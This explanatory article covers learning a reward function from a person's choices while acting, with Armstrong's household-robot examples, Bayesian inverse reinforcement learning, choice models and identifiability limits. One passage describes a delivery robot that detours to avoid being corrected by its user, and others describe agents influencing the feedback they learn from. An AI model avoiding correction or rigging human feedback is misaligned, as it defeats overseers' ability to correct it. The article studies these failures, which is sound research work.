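# Learning a reward function from a person's choices while acting on it

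## An agent that acts while it is still learning what to value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A rule called the reward function turns what happened into a number, which is the agent's reward. Usually a programmer writes this rule in advance. In reward learning, the agent instead infers it from evidence about what a person wants, such as the person's answers, corrections or choices. The agent often has to start work before the evidence is complete, so it must act on its best guess while it continues to learn. This is difficult because its actions can affect the evidence it learns from.

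People turn to reward learning because hand-written rules tend to go wrong. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how this usually happens. A designer starts with a simple proxy for the goal, the agent finds an unwanted behaviour that scores well, the designer adds a requirement, and the cycle repeats. A person who stays involved while the agent learns can catch such exploits as they appear.

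In *Reward function learning*, the first of two blog posts with that title, Armstrong (2018) imagines a household robot that can cook or wash and whose owner has switched it on without saying which to do. The robot starts in the middle of a six-square floor plan, with two uncooked pizzas one square to the north and a splatter of mud one square to the south. It does a chore by entering the square, and turns itself off by walking into a wall. There are two candidate reward functions. One gives half a point for each pizza cooked, the other gives half a point for each splatter washed, and both subtract a twentieth of a point for every turn the robot stays on. The best plan is to go north and switch off if the cooking function is right, for a total of 0.95, and to go south and switch off if the washing function is right, for a total of 0.45. In the second post, the owner sits at the east end of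 the floor plan and will name the chore as soon as the robot gets there. The robot can then start on the pizzas, start on the mud, or first spend some turns going to the owner to find out which chore to do.

### Two stages or a single run

Many learning systems never face that choice, because they finish learning before they start acting. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) describes the learner in the classical form as a passive observer that cannot influence the expert. Deployment often follows the same pattern. *Position* (2026), a position paper on deployed reinforcement learning, describes systems that search for a good policy, stop learning, and then run with that policy fixed. When learning and acting are separate stages,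 the agent's decisions cannot change the demonstrations, which already exist by the time it has a decision to make.

"Online" in the title of the 2020 paper means that there is no separate learning stage. Armstrong and colleagues also speak of a "one life" approach, in which the agent learns its reward function and optimises for it in a single run, and everything it does in that run counts. The trip to the owner uses up turns, and a pizza cooked too early stays cooked. These are ordinary drawbacks of gathering information. The new problem is that the agent can try to influence the person's feedback, since a different answer from the owner would mean a different reward.

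An essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, gives a practical reason to accept a system that learns while it acts, even though learning and acting could be separate stages. We would like AI systems to ask their users when they are uncertain, and a system that stops learning before it starts acting cannot learn from those exchanges.

The same essay shows how a careless mixture of learning and acting can fail. A delivery robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting a parcel at home and 40% to the user wanting it at the office. Its simple rule is to find the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, then maximise that function, so it heads for the house. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will correct the robot if they see it going the wrong way. The function the robot is now maximising gives home delivery a score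 of 1 and office delivery a score of 0. Meeting the user brings a 40% chance of ending up at the office, which lowers the expected score from 1 to 0.6. The robot will therefore avoid being corrected by taking any detour that lowers its score by less than 0.4. The essay treats this as a fault in the simple rule that can be repaired in at least two ways, not as a serious obstacle to learning values in general.

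In the interactive version of inverse reinforcement learning, a vehicle may learn what a pedestrian wants while it drives, and a network defender may learn an attacker's goal while defending. Both also have goals of their own. The household robot's only goal is to maximise the owner's reward function, so if it is wrong about what the owner wants, it is also wrong about what to pursue.

### Where the problem comes from

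The early literature is small, and much of it is by Armstrong. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed "value learners", agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (here, another name for a reward function) as long as someone supplies an idea of what counts as evidence about it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn others and how likely it is to tamper with the process. Armstrong thought the problem was worse for an agent that has to "learn on the job", and a 2016 workshop paper by Armstrong and Jan Leike examined that case. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, summarised it as a study of the incentives of an agent that learns about the reward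 function while maximising the reward. The 2018 posts explained informally that looking up what is right on a read-only list is very different from looking it up on a list the agent can also write on. Most of the definitions that follow come from the 2020 paper, which Armstrong and Leike wrote with Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

### Histories, policies and environments

At each step the agent takes an action a from a finite set and receives an observation o from another finite set. After m steps the record is a history of length m:

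hₘ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₘoₘ

Every run lasts exactly n steps. A complete history, hₙ, covers all n steps, and h₀ is the empty history before the first move. The 2018 posts use m and n the other way round, with m for the full length and n for the steps taken so far.

A policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after a history and an action. Everything outside the agent, including the person, belongs to the environment, so when the owner says "cook", the robot receives an observation like any other.

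A history comes about by turns, action then observation, so its probability is a product:

P(hₘ | π, μ) = P(a₁ | h₀, π) · P(o₁ | h₀a₁, μ) · … · P(aₘ | hₘ₋₁, π) · P(oₘ | hₘ₋₁aₘ, μ)

Suppose the robot's policy sends it east from the start with probability 0.8, and east again from the next square with probability 0.9. In an environment whose owner wants cooking, the history "east, empty square, east, 'cook'" has probability 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. If the owner wants washing, the last factor is 0, so the history has probability 0.

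The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. The probability of a history under ξ is its average probability across those environments, weighted by the prior. If the robot thinks the two owners equally likely, the history above has probability 0.36. Updating on that history with Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.72 / 0.36 = 1 that the owner is the one who wants cooking. The policy's own factors, 0.8 and 0.9, appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The robot's beliefs about the environment therefore depend on what it did and saw, but not on how likely it was to act that way. It should end up with the same belief even if it had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of going east.

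Current work on general reinforcement learning uses nearly the same notation. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), policies and environments are functions of the whole history, but each message from the environment contains a reward as well as an observation. A reward learner gets only observations and has to work out the reward from them.

The more familiar framework is the Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. Armstrong's posts used a version of it with hidden states. The 2020 paper dropped states altogether, so it need not assume that a person's answer today is independent of what the agent said to that person last week. Researchers on continual learning, where agents never stop adapting, have also moved away from Markov decision processes, for their own reasons. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations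 for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, list the Markov decision process among four standard foundations that they consider antithetical to continual learning. The history formalism in *Position* also fits the one-life setting, because the agent can never pass a history back into the environment once it has occurred, just as a robot that has heard its owner's answer cannot go back and ask for the first time.

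### Reward functions on histories

A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. Most reinforcement learning uses a narrower kind of reward, called "Markov", that depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a task that the narrower kind of reward function cannot capture. A robot should bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations in the building. If the state is the robot's location, its final move into the office can be the same with or without the coffee, so a reward based on locations and moves must be the same in both cases. Rewarding visits to the coffee machine does not help, because the robot could collect that reward repeatedly without delivering anything. A function of the history can give 1 if the robot visited the machine before the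 office and broke nothing on the way, and 0 otherwise.

Another way to repair the example is to enlarge the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the robot a small memory that records whether it has the coffee yet, which makes the reward Markov in location and memory together. So what one counts as the state partly determines whether a want depends on history. A memory of fixed size cannot record everything, such as an unlimited count of visits to a square, but in a run of n steps the whole history can always serve as the state. The number of states can then be very large, since four actions and ten observations give 40 possible steps and about 10¹⁶ histories of length ten.

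That drawback is one reason why Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, set history-based rewards aside and asked which tasks Markov rewards can capture. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them. In one of their small cases, there are two situations and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses the first action in at least one situation, as three of the four possible policies do. If a Markov reward makes all three optimal, then switching to the second action in either situation does not lower the expected return. Switching in both does not lower it either, so the one unacceptable policy is also optimal. A Markov reward can still put that policy last if the person will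 tolerate unequal scores among the other three. In any run that passes through both situations, a reward on histories can give 1 if the first action occurs anywhere.

The objection about size is fair for anyone who has to compute with these functions, but it has less force in a theory of what can go wrong, where nobody needs to write out the whole table. A less obvious limit is that R depends only on the agent's actions and observations, so it cannot directly score a broken vase that the agent never sees. It can score the probability that the vase is broken given the history, but that probability depends on the prior ξ.

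There are two conventions for the score itself. The 2018 posts give a reward r at every step, a function of the history up to that step, and add up the run:

R(hₙ) = r(h₁) + r(h₂) + … + r(hₙ)

When the robot goes north and then switches off, the cooking function gives a reward of 0.95 at the first step and zero afterwards. The 2020 paper instead gives the complete history a single score of 0.95, often called a return. The sum above converts the rewards for each step into a return. The reverse conversion assigns zero reward before step n and the whole return at step n. This discards the information about which step produced which reward, and a learning algorithm may need longer to find a good plan, but the ranking of plans stays the same. If the agent is unsure of its reward function, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the agent judges every step of the run by the same beliefs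 about reward, and its beliefs at step three may differ from those at step n.

Fixing the number of steps n also guarantees that a best policy exists, provided there are finitely many actions and observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows very general utility functions on infinite histories, with the discounted sum of rewards as one special case, and some of these functions have no best policy. In one example, the agent should take a certain action eventually, but it always does better by taking it one step later.

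### The learning process

The remaining piece is the rule that leads from evidence to reward function. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process, ρ, as a conditional probability distribution over reward functions given a complete history:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

For the robot with an owner, ρ gives the cooking function probability 1 if the owner said "cook" during the run, the washing function probability 1 if the owner said "wash", and each function probability one half if the robot never asked.

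The definition is deliberately broad. Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, observed that question-and-answer sessions, cooperative learning algorithms and plain observation of human behaviour all end with the agent assigning a probability to each candidate reward function. The definition covers only these final probabilities. Beliefs partway through a run need a further rule, and the 2020 paper gives a natural one only for unriggable processes, in which the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected reward function. The 2018 posts used an even broader definition, in which ρ could depend on the agent's policy as well as on the history.

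The definition is also broad enough to include processes that few people would call learning. In the first of the 2018 posts, the robot has no owner to ask. The floor plan has a lever for washing at its west end and a lever for cooking at its east end, and ρ gives probability 1 to the chore whose lever the robot visited last. Formally, this is as much a learning process as the one with the owner. Armstrong says it feels much more like optimisation, with ρ as one more part of the reward, and regards that as the problem. The test for distinguishing such cases is whether the process is influenceable, meaning that it does something other than reveal a reward function the environment had already fixed.

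In these examples, a single word from the owner settles what the owner wants, but most people give weaker evidence. If the owner silently reaches for a saucepan, ρ needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with given wants is to do that.

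## How a person's choice becomes evidence about their reward function

An owner who reaches for a saucepan probably wants to cook, but may only be moving it to get at the mop. Suppose that, under the agent's choice model, an owner who wants cooking reaches for the saucepan with probability 0.6, and an owner who wants washing does so with probability 0.2. If the agent initially considered the two chores equally likely, it should now consider cooking three times as likely as washing, so its belief in cooking is 0.75.

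That calculation applies Bayes' rule. The agent begins with a prior, P(R), which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R. The choice model gives the likelihood, P(c | R, h), which is the probability that a person with reward function R makes choice c after history h. After seeing the choice, the agent multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood. The products here are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for cooking and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for washing. The agent then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

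Since the person belongs to the environment, each choice reaches the agent as an observation. If the person makes one choice at every step, the agent's beliefs after m steps are

P(R | hₘ) ∝ P(R) · P(c₁ | R, h₀a₁) · P(c₂ | R, h₁a₂) · … · P(cₘ | R, hₘ₋₁aₘ)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent still has to rescale. Each factor depends on the whole history before the choice, including the agent's own latest action, because people respond to what they have just seen the agent do. Observations that have nothing to do with the person's wants, such as an empty square, are equally likely under every candidate and cancel out in the rescaling.

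The agent can also update its beliefs one choice at a time, using the posterior after each choice as the prior for the next. The procedure is therefore a learning process ρ that also gives the agent beliefs partway through the run.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The usual choice model treats people as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes:

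P(c | R, h) = exp(β · V(c)) / Σₓ exp(β · V(x))

Here V(x) is the value of option x to a person with reward function R after history h, and the sum runs over all the person's options. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding 10 to the value of every option leaves them the same.

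Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this exponential model, and derive it from the single assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available. The distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

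Suppose the owner chooses repeatedly between cooking and washing, and the preferred chore is worth 1 more than the other. With β = 1, an owner who prefers cooking will choose it with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, while an owner who prefers washing will choose cooking with probability 0.27. A cooking choice is therefore e ≈ 2.72 times as likely from an owner who prefers cooking as from one who prefers washing. If the agent initially considers the two preferences equally likely, the probability it assigns to the owner preferring cooking is 0.73 after one cooking choice, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three.

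The pattern is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two beliefs:

log-odds after a cooking choice = log-odds before it + β

A washing choice subtracts β from the log-odds, so if the owner washes after cooking three times, the belief falls back to 0.88. One choice by a person with β = 3 changes the log-odds as much as three choices by a person with β = 1. If β = 0, both kinds of owner cook half the time, so the log-odds never change and the agent learns nothing, however many choices it sees.

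With these two candidates, an owner who cooks, washes, cooks and washes again also leaves the agent's beliefs where they started. Most people would notice the alternation, but the agent can only do so if it has a candidate that depends on the history. We therefore add a third, "prefers not to repeat the last task", under which the chore that the owner did not do last time is worth 1 more. Under this candidate, both chores are equally likely at first because there is no previous task. The owner chooses one step at a time. From equal priors and with β = 1, the beliefs change as follows.

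| After | Prefers cooking | Prefers washing | Prefers not to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| no choices | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| cook | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| cook, wash | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| cook, wash, cook | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| cook, wash, cook, wash | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The last row comes from multiplying four likelihoods for each candidate. The product is 0.73² × 0.27² ≈ 0.039 for both "prefers cooking" and "prefers washing", and 0.5 × 0.73³ ≈ 0.195 for "prefers not to repeat", which is about 72% of the total. The order of the choices now matters. If the owner had cooked twice and then washed twice, the probability of "prefers not to repeat" would be only about 25%.

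### The origin in inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) brought together the prior, the exponential likelihood and the posterior. Earlier inverse reinforcement learning had looked for a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir argued that there is usually too little information to identify one. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads by chance back to the same state or to one of two others. The expert may value that state, or may go there only for the chance of reaching a particular one of the other two. A probability distribution over reward functions can include all three explanations.

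Their V is the optimal Q-value, which is the total reward the expert can expect from taking an action now and acting optimally ever after, with later rewards counting for less. They write α where later authors write β. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, and so is not experimenting. They also assume that the expert follows the same policy throughout, whatever has happened before, which lets them treat each choice as independent of the others, given the reward function and the current state. The owner who dislikes repeating a chore violates this second assumption, unless the state records which chore came last.

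The prior encodes what one already knows about the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when one knows nothing, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and a prior with peaks at both the high and low ends for tasks with a few goals. They also show that, if the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, an earlier algorithm that returned one reward function is equivalent to taking the peak of their posterior under a particular prior. Posteriors over reward functions often have several peaks, so the highest one may represent the distribution poorly.

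A person who is still learning how the environment works may change their policy over time, so *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) dropped the assumption of a fixed policy. For each candidate reward function, its algorithm simulates a separate learner with that reward function. It uses the simulated learner's current policy to compute the likelihood of the next demonstration, then updates the simulation with the rewards that the demonstration would have brought.

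In their simplest example, one button yields an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability the outcomes are switched. If that probability is one half, the buttons make no difference, so an expert who knows this reveals no preference by pressing one. A learner who doesn't know it will tend to press the same button again after getting the preferred fruit and switch after getting the other, which reveals the preference. This inference depends on using the right model of the person. In a gridworld with 25 candidate reward functions, Giles and Chan modeled learners as fixed experts and vice versa. After 181 demonstrations, the probability of the true reward function had barely risen from its initial 4%.

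### Corrections, commands and the off switch

People make a choice when they pick a chore, but also when they push a robot aside, tell it to stop, or compare two of its attempts. Jeon and colleagues observed that the same formula covers these cases once one specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because a reward function can directly score only what a robot does, not a sentence or a push.

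In a comparison, the options are the two attempts, and each stands for itself. In a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and the grounding maps each push to a smoothly altered version of the robot's planned path. With the off switch, the person can press it, which stands for the robot stopping where it is, or do nothing, which stands for the robot carrying on.

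We can apply this to the household robot from the first of Armstrong's 2018 posts. Suppose the owner switches it off just before it steps south to wash the mud. Stopping is worth 0, while carrying on would have been worth 0.45 under the washing function and −0.05 under the cooking function. With β = 1, the probability of pressing the switch is 0.39 for an owner who wants washing and 0.51 for one who wants cooking, so if the robot initially gives cooking a probability of 0.5, that probability rises only to 0.57. With β = 10 it rises to 0.98. The update is small at β = 1 because a person with that β is not very sensitive to reward differences of half a point. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

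The meaning of a command depends partly on what else the person could have said. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by including these alternatives in the sum in its denominator. Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment similarly. Studies had found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a punishment counts as evidence that the expected behaviour was better than what the robot did.

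An agent that receives several kinds of signal can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind, provided the signals are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues add that the person also chooses which kind of signal to give, and that this choice is evidence too. If a robot's owner reached for the off switch when they could have given it a gentle push, the robot was probably doing something worse than taking a slightly wrong path.

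Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the agent may get it wrong. If an owner cooks because the mop is broken, cooking was the only option. It then has probability 1 under every candidate reward function and is not evidence for any of them, but an agent that does not know the mop is broken will count it as a preference.

### Bridging assumptions

In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong (2020) describes a diner who orders Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant, comments on how much they enjoyed it, recommends it to friends and comes back for more. Ordinarily this behavior shows that the diner likes the dish. It shows very little if the diner owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the hot pot, or if the owner is the diner's boss or probation officer. The behavior is also weaker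 evidence, to a different extent and for different reasons, if the owner is the diner's child or lover.

In an invented example, a visit is worth 1 to a person who likes hot pot and −1 to a person who does not, staying home is worth 0, and β = 1. A visit then raises an agent's belief that the person likes hot pot from 0.5 to 0.73. If staying home would anger the mobster and is therefore worth −5, a person who likes hot pot goes with probability 0.998 and one who dislikes it goes with probability 0.982, so a visit leaves the belief at about 0.50. After three visits the belief should be 0.51, but an agent that does not know about the debt will have reached 0.95.

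Armstrong calls any assumption that links behaviour to preference a "bridging assumption". Examples include the Boltzmann-rational model and an account of how a debt affects a person's options. In an earlier post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020), Armstrong argued that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because deciding how to update it is almost the whole problem.

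An agent that starts with only a 10% belief in "prefers cooking" will reach 69% after three cooking choices with β = 1, so a poor prior does limited damage as long as it rules nothing out. A mistaken likelihood does more damage as evidence accumulates, because each further visit to the restaurant would add to the error.

Armstrong wants a joint prior over reward functions and the ways people behave, so that the agent can learn about both together. But such a prior must already contain the bridging assumptions, and Armstrong thinks the usual one, that people know their own reward function and are noisily rational, is false. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputed other parts of Armstrong's argument but agreed that updating as if people were rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

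A person's beliefs are part of the context too. In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. Models known as Bayesian theory of mind handle this by assigning probabilities to what the person believes as well as to what they want. The likelihood of a choice is then an average over the possible beliefs b:

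P(c | R, h) = Σ_b P(c | R, b, h) · P(b | h)

If the agent already knows that Ben hates anchovies, most of the posterior goes to the explanation that Ben picked up the wrong can.

### Computing the posterior

With three candidates, computing the posterior takes a few multiplications. When rewards can take any value in each of many states, the total needed for rescaling is usually impossible to calculate exactly. Ramachandran and Amir used sampling to avoid calculating it. Their algorithm moves randomly through the space of reward functions and accepts or rejects each step using the ratio of the posteriors at two neighbouring points, where the unknown total cancels out. The likelihood still takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out the best plan under a reward function before it can tell how good the expert's choice was.

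*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes that reduce the computation needed to infer rewards. Its method, QVIRL, learns a distribution over optimal Q-values instead of over rewards. Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the planning problem, but computing an action's reward from Q-values only requires subtracting the discounted value of the situation it leads to from the action's Q-value. QVIRL also replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution (here a Gaussian) to the posterior.

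The test of QVIRL used 100 random gridworlds, with five short demonstrations in each. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90%, compared with 89% for a slower sampling method and 52% for an earlier variational method, which was badly overconfident. QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. On the video game Pong, it scored 19.7 after 20 demonstrations, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that gives no posterior.

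Exact calculation is still possible when there are few enough candidate reward functions to list. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated 624 users who choose among three flights according to departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a fixed reward function and always picks the best flight, so each choice rules out the candidates that rank another flight higher. An assistant that updated exactly on these choices correctly predicted 58% of new choices after one round and 81% after five. Human participants, tested on 48 of the users, correctly predicted 39% after one round and 47% after five.

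*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) tested language models from 2024 and early 2025. They did much worse than the exact assistant, and most improved little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. According to the paper, untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

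Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma to imitate the exact assistant, including its wrong guesses, and it reached 76% after five rounds, compared with only 61% when trained on the users' true choices. The wrong guesses probably help because they show what a reasonable assistant would conclude from limited evidence, whereas the true choices reflect knowledge that no assistant could have yet. The improvement also held for hotel recommendations and shopping for real products, where nobody had written down an exact model.

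A model can match the exact assistant's answers without holding anything like a posterior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained versions of Gemma in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained to imitate the exact assistant agreed with it on 84% of recommendations, and the version trained on true choices agreed with it on 69%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference, which is correct for users whose preferences do not depend on history.

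Linear readouts from the middle layers of both networks could recover beliefs about the user's preferences, more accurately in the network trained to imitate the assistant. Copying that network's beliefs into the other one improved its recommendations, but they were still not as good as the imitation-trained network's. This is fairly good evidence that the training produced both usable beliefs and a better way of acting on them, though the task had only four features and one kind of user.

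Language models can also supply the likelihood, which is useful when the evidence is a sentence. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each candidate is a small program that describes how a game works and what it rewards. When another player gives advice, a language model estimates how likely a speaker who believed each program would be to say those words. The language model does not accurately capture how people talk, but the update depends only on how likely the advice is under each candidate relative to the others. Halving the likelihood under every candidate would leave the update unchanged, so errors do harm only when they favour some candidates over others.

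*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they account for an expert's demonstrations. People can read and check the code, which is hard to do with a neural network. But the search returns one reward function rather than a distribution over reward functions, so an agent that acts on it has no measure of how uncertain it should be.

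## What observed choices leave undetermined

An agent could observe a person's choices forever and still be unsure, or wrong, about what the person wants. Some reward functions predict the same choices, so no choice is evidence for one of them over another. The agent also interprets every choice using a model of how the person chooses, and if that model is false, observing more choices may not correct the error.

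### Reward functions that predict the same choices

One possible reward function gives 0 to everything. If an agent assumes that people always pick an option that is best for them, it can never rule this function out, because any option is best when all are worth the same. The Boltzmann-rational model instead predicts that a person with no wants will choose at random, so the all-zero function soon becomes very unlikely if the owner cooks nine times out of ten.

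Under that model, choices still do not reveal a constant added to the reward when every run lasts n steps, because 10 extra points per step raise the value of every option equally. If the person could end the run early, the constant would affect their choices, because each further step would earn 10 extra points.

Another undetectable change is potential shaping, a bonus for reaching some situations that the person pays back on leaving them. Let Φ be any function from histories to numbers that is 0 for complete histories, and change the reward at each step to

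r′(hₜ) = r(hₜ) + Φ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

From history hₜ to the end of the run, the extra terms add up to

[Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)] + … + [Φ(hₙ) − Φ(hₙ₋₁)] = Φ(hₙ) − Φ(hₜ) = −Φ(hₜ)

Some changes to a reward function add the same total whatever the person does next, so they cannot affect the choices of someone who plans to the end of the run. If an owner gains 5 extra points on entering the kitchen and loses 5 on leaving it or when the run ends, the points cancel and the owner has no more reason to go in than before. An owner who looked only one step ahead would see a bonus for going in.

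The set of equivalent reward functions is much larger when rewards depend on histories rather than states. Φ then has one adjustable value per incomplete history instead of one per state, and with four actions and ten observations, a run of ten steps has more than 200 trillion incomplete histories. Armstrong and colleagues scored only complete histories in 2020, which reduces all this shaping to a single added constant, −Φ(h₀).

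A second kind of ambiguity remains. Each history occurs at most once in a run, so a reward function on histories can agree with "prefers cooking" up to today and favour washing from tomorrow. Both functions give the choices so far the same likelihood, so the ratio of their probabilities is unchanged from the prior. A function can also overfit the record. When the owner cooked, washed, cooked and washed again, "prefers not to repeat" gave those choices a likelihood of 0.195. A function that adds a point for each step of exactly that sequence gives them about 0.29. Only the prior can count against such functions, so the agent's predictions for tomorrow depend heavily on which histories the prior treats as alike.

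### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the person's choices lead to the same plan. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A source of evidence is good enough for a given purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same evidence also give the same answer for that purpose. They assumed unlimited data and a correct choice model to isolate the ambiguity.

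The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person provably leaves two changes to the reward function undetermined: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Neither change alters the ranking of policies in the environment where the person was choosing, so an agent that acts in that environment can ignore both.

Most of the other kinds of evidence studied are also enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is comparisons between outcomes by a person who never makes a mistake. Someone who always ranks a feast above a sandwich, and a sandwich above nothing, has not revealed whether they would swap the sandwich for an even chance of the feast or nothing. A Boltzmann-rational person does reveal this, because they make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

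The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose a person often buys a box that contains an apple half the time and a banana otherwise, and the agent works out that the box is worth 0.5 to them. The apple and banana could be worth 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 100 and −99. If another shop puts apples in 60% of its boxes, its box is worth 0.6, 0.4 or 20.4 under those three reward functions. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, reward functions that fit all the behaviour in the first can give that action any expected reward in the second.

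The theorem requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as rewards on histories can. It also describes the usual situation of an agent acting on a person's behalf. A robot has a different body and different options from its owner, so its actions rarely lead to outcomes with the same odds as the owner's. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), watching the person in several suitably different environments can guarantee transfer even if the reward function stays ambiguous.

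### People who do not choose what they want

All of this assumed that the agent has the right choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early demonstration of what can happen when the model is wrong. It modelled people who discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discounting. Such people make plans that they later abandon. For example, they may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, yet take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

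In the main example, a person walks to lunch and can eat at a vegetarian café or a donut shop. Let the café be worth 3, the donuts 2, and k = 1. With the donut shop four steps away and the café six, the discounted values are 0.40 for the donuts and 0.43 for the café, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the discounted values are 2 for the donuts and 1 for the café, which is two steps further on. A "naive" person does not foresee this reversal and eats donuts, while a "sophisticated" person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

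Evans and colleagues inferred a person's tastes together with their beliefs, their discounting, the noise in their choices and whether they were naive or sophisticated. In one example, the person ate donuts on two outings and reached the café on a third. Under a model without time inconsistency, the person prefers donuts and the café visit is noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because taking the long way round looks like an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. This is weak support for the inference, and the judges' opinion is a doubtful standard anyway, as Evans and colleagues recognised when they called for alternatives to it.

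Evans's talk slides, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, list procrastination and temptation among several simple problems in which standard inference can go arbitrarily wrong but a modified model can recover the true preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared the two approaches in random environments and a driving task. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality made rewards easier to infer when the model accounted for them correctly. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. An agent that assumes they can see both will conclude that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one.

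### Separating wants from habits of planning

In those studies, the researchers knew which biases to put in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an agent could work them out from behaviour. Their term "planner" means any rule p that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases. The agent is given the person's policy π and has to find a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. They assume the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so limited data is not a factor.

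Even then, every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed policy. If an owner always cooks, for example, at least three explanations fit that behavior perfectly.

| How the owner plans | What the owner wants | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | R, which rewards cooking | Help with the cooking |
| Picks the worst option | −R, which penalises cooking | Prevent the cooking |
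| Cooks out of habit | Nothing (all rewards are 0) | Anything |

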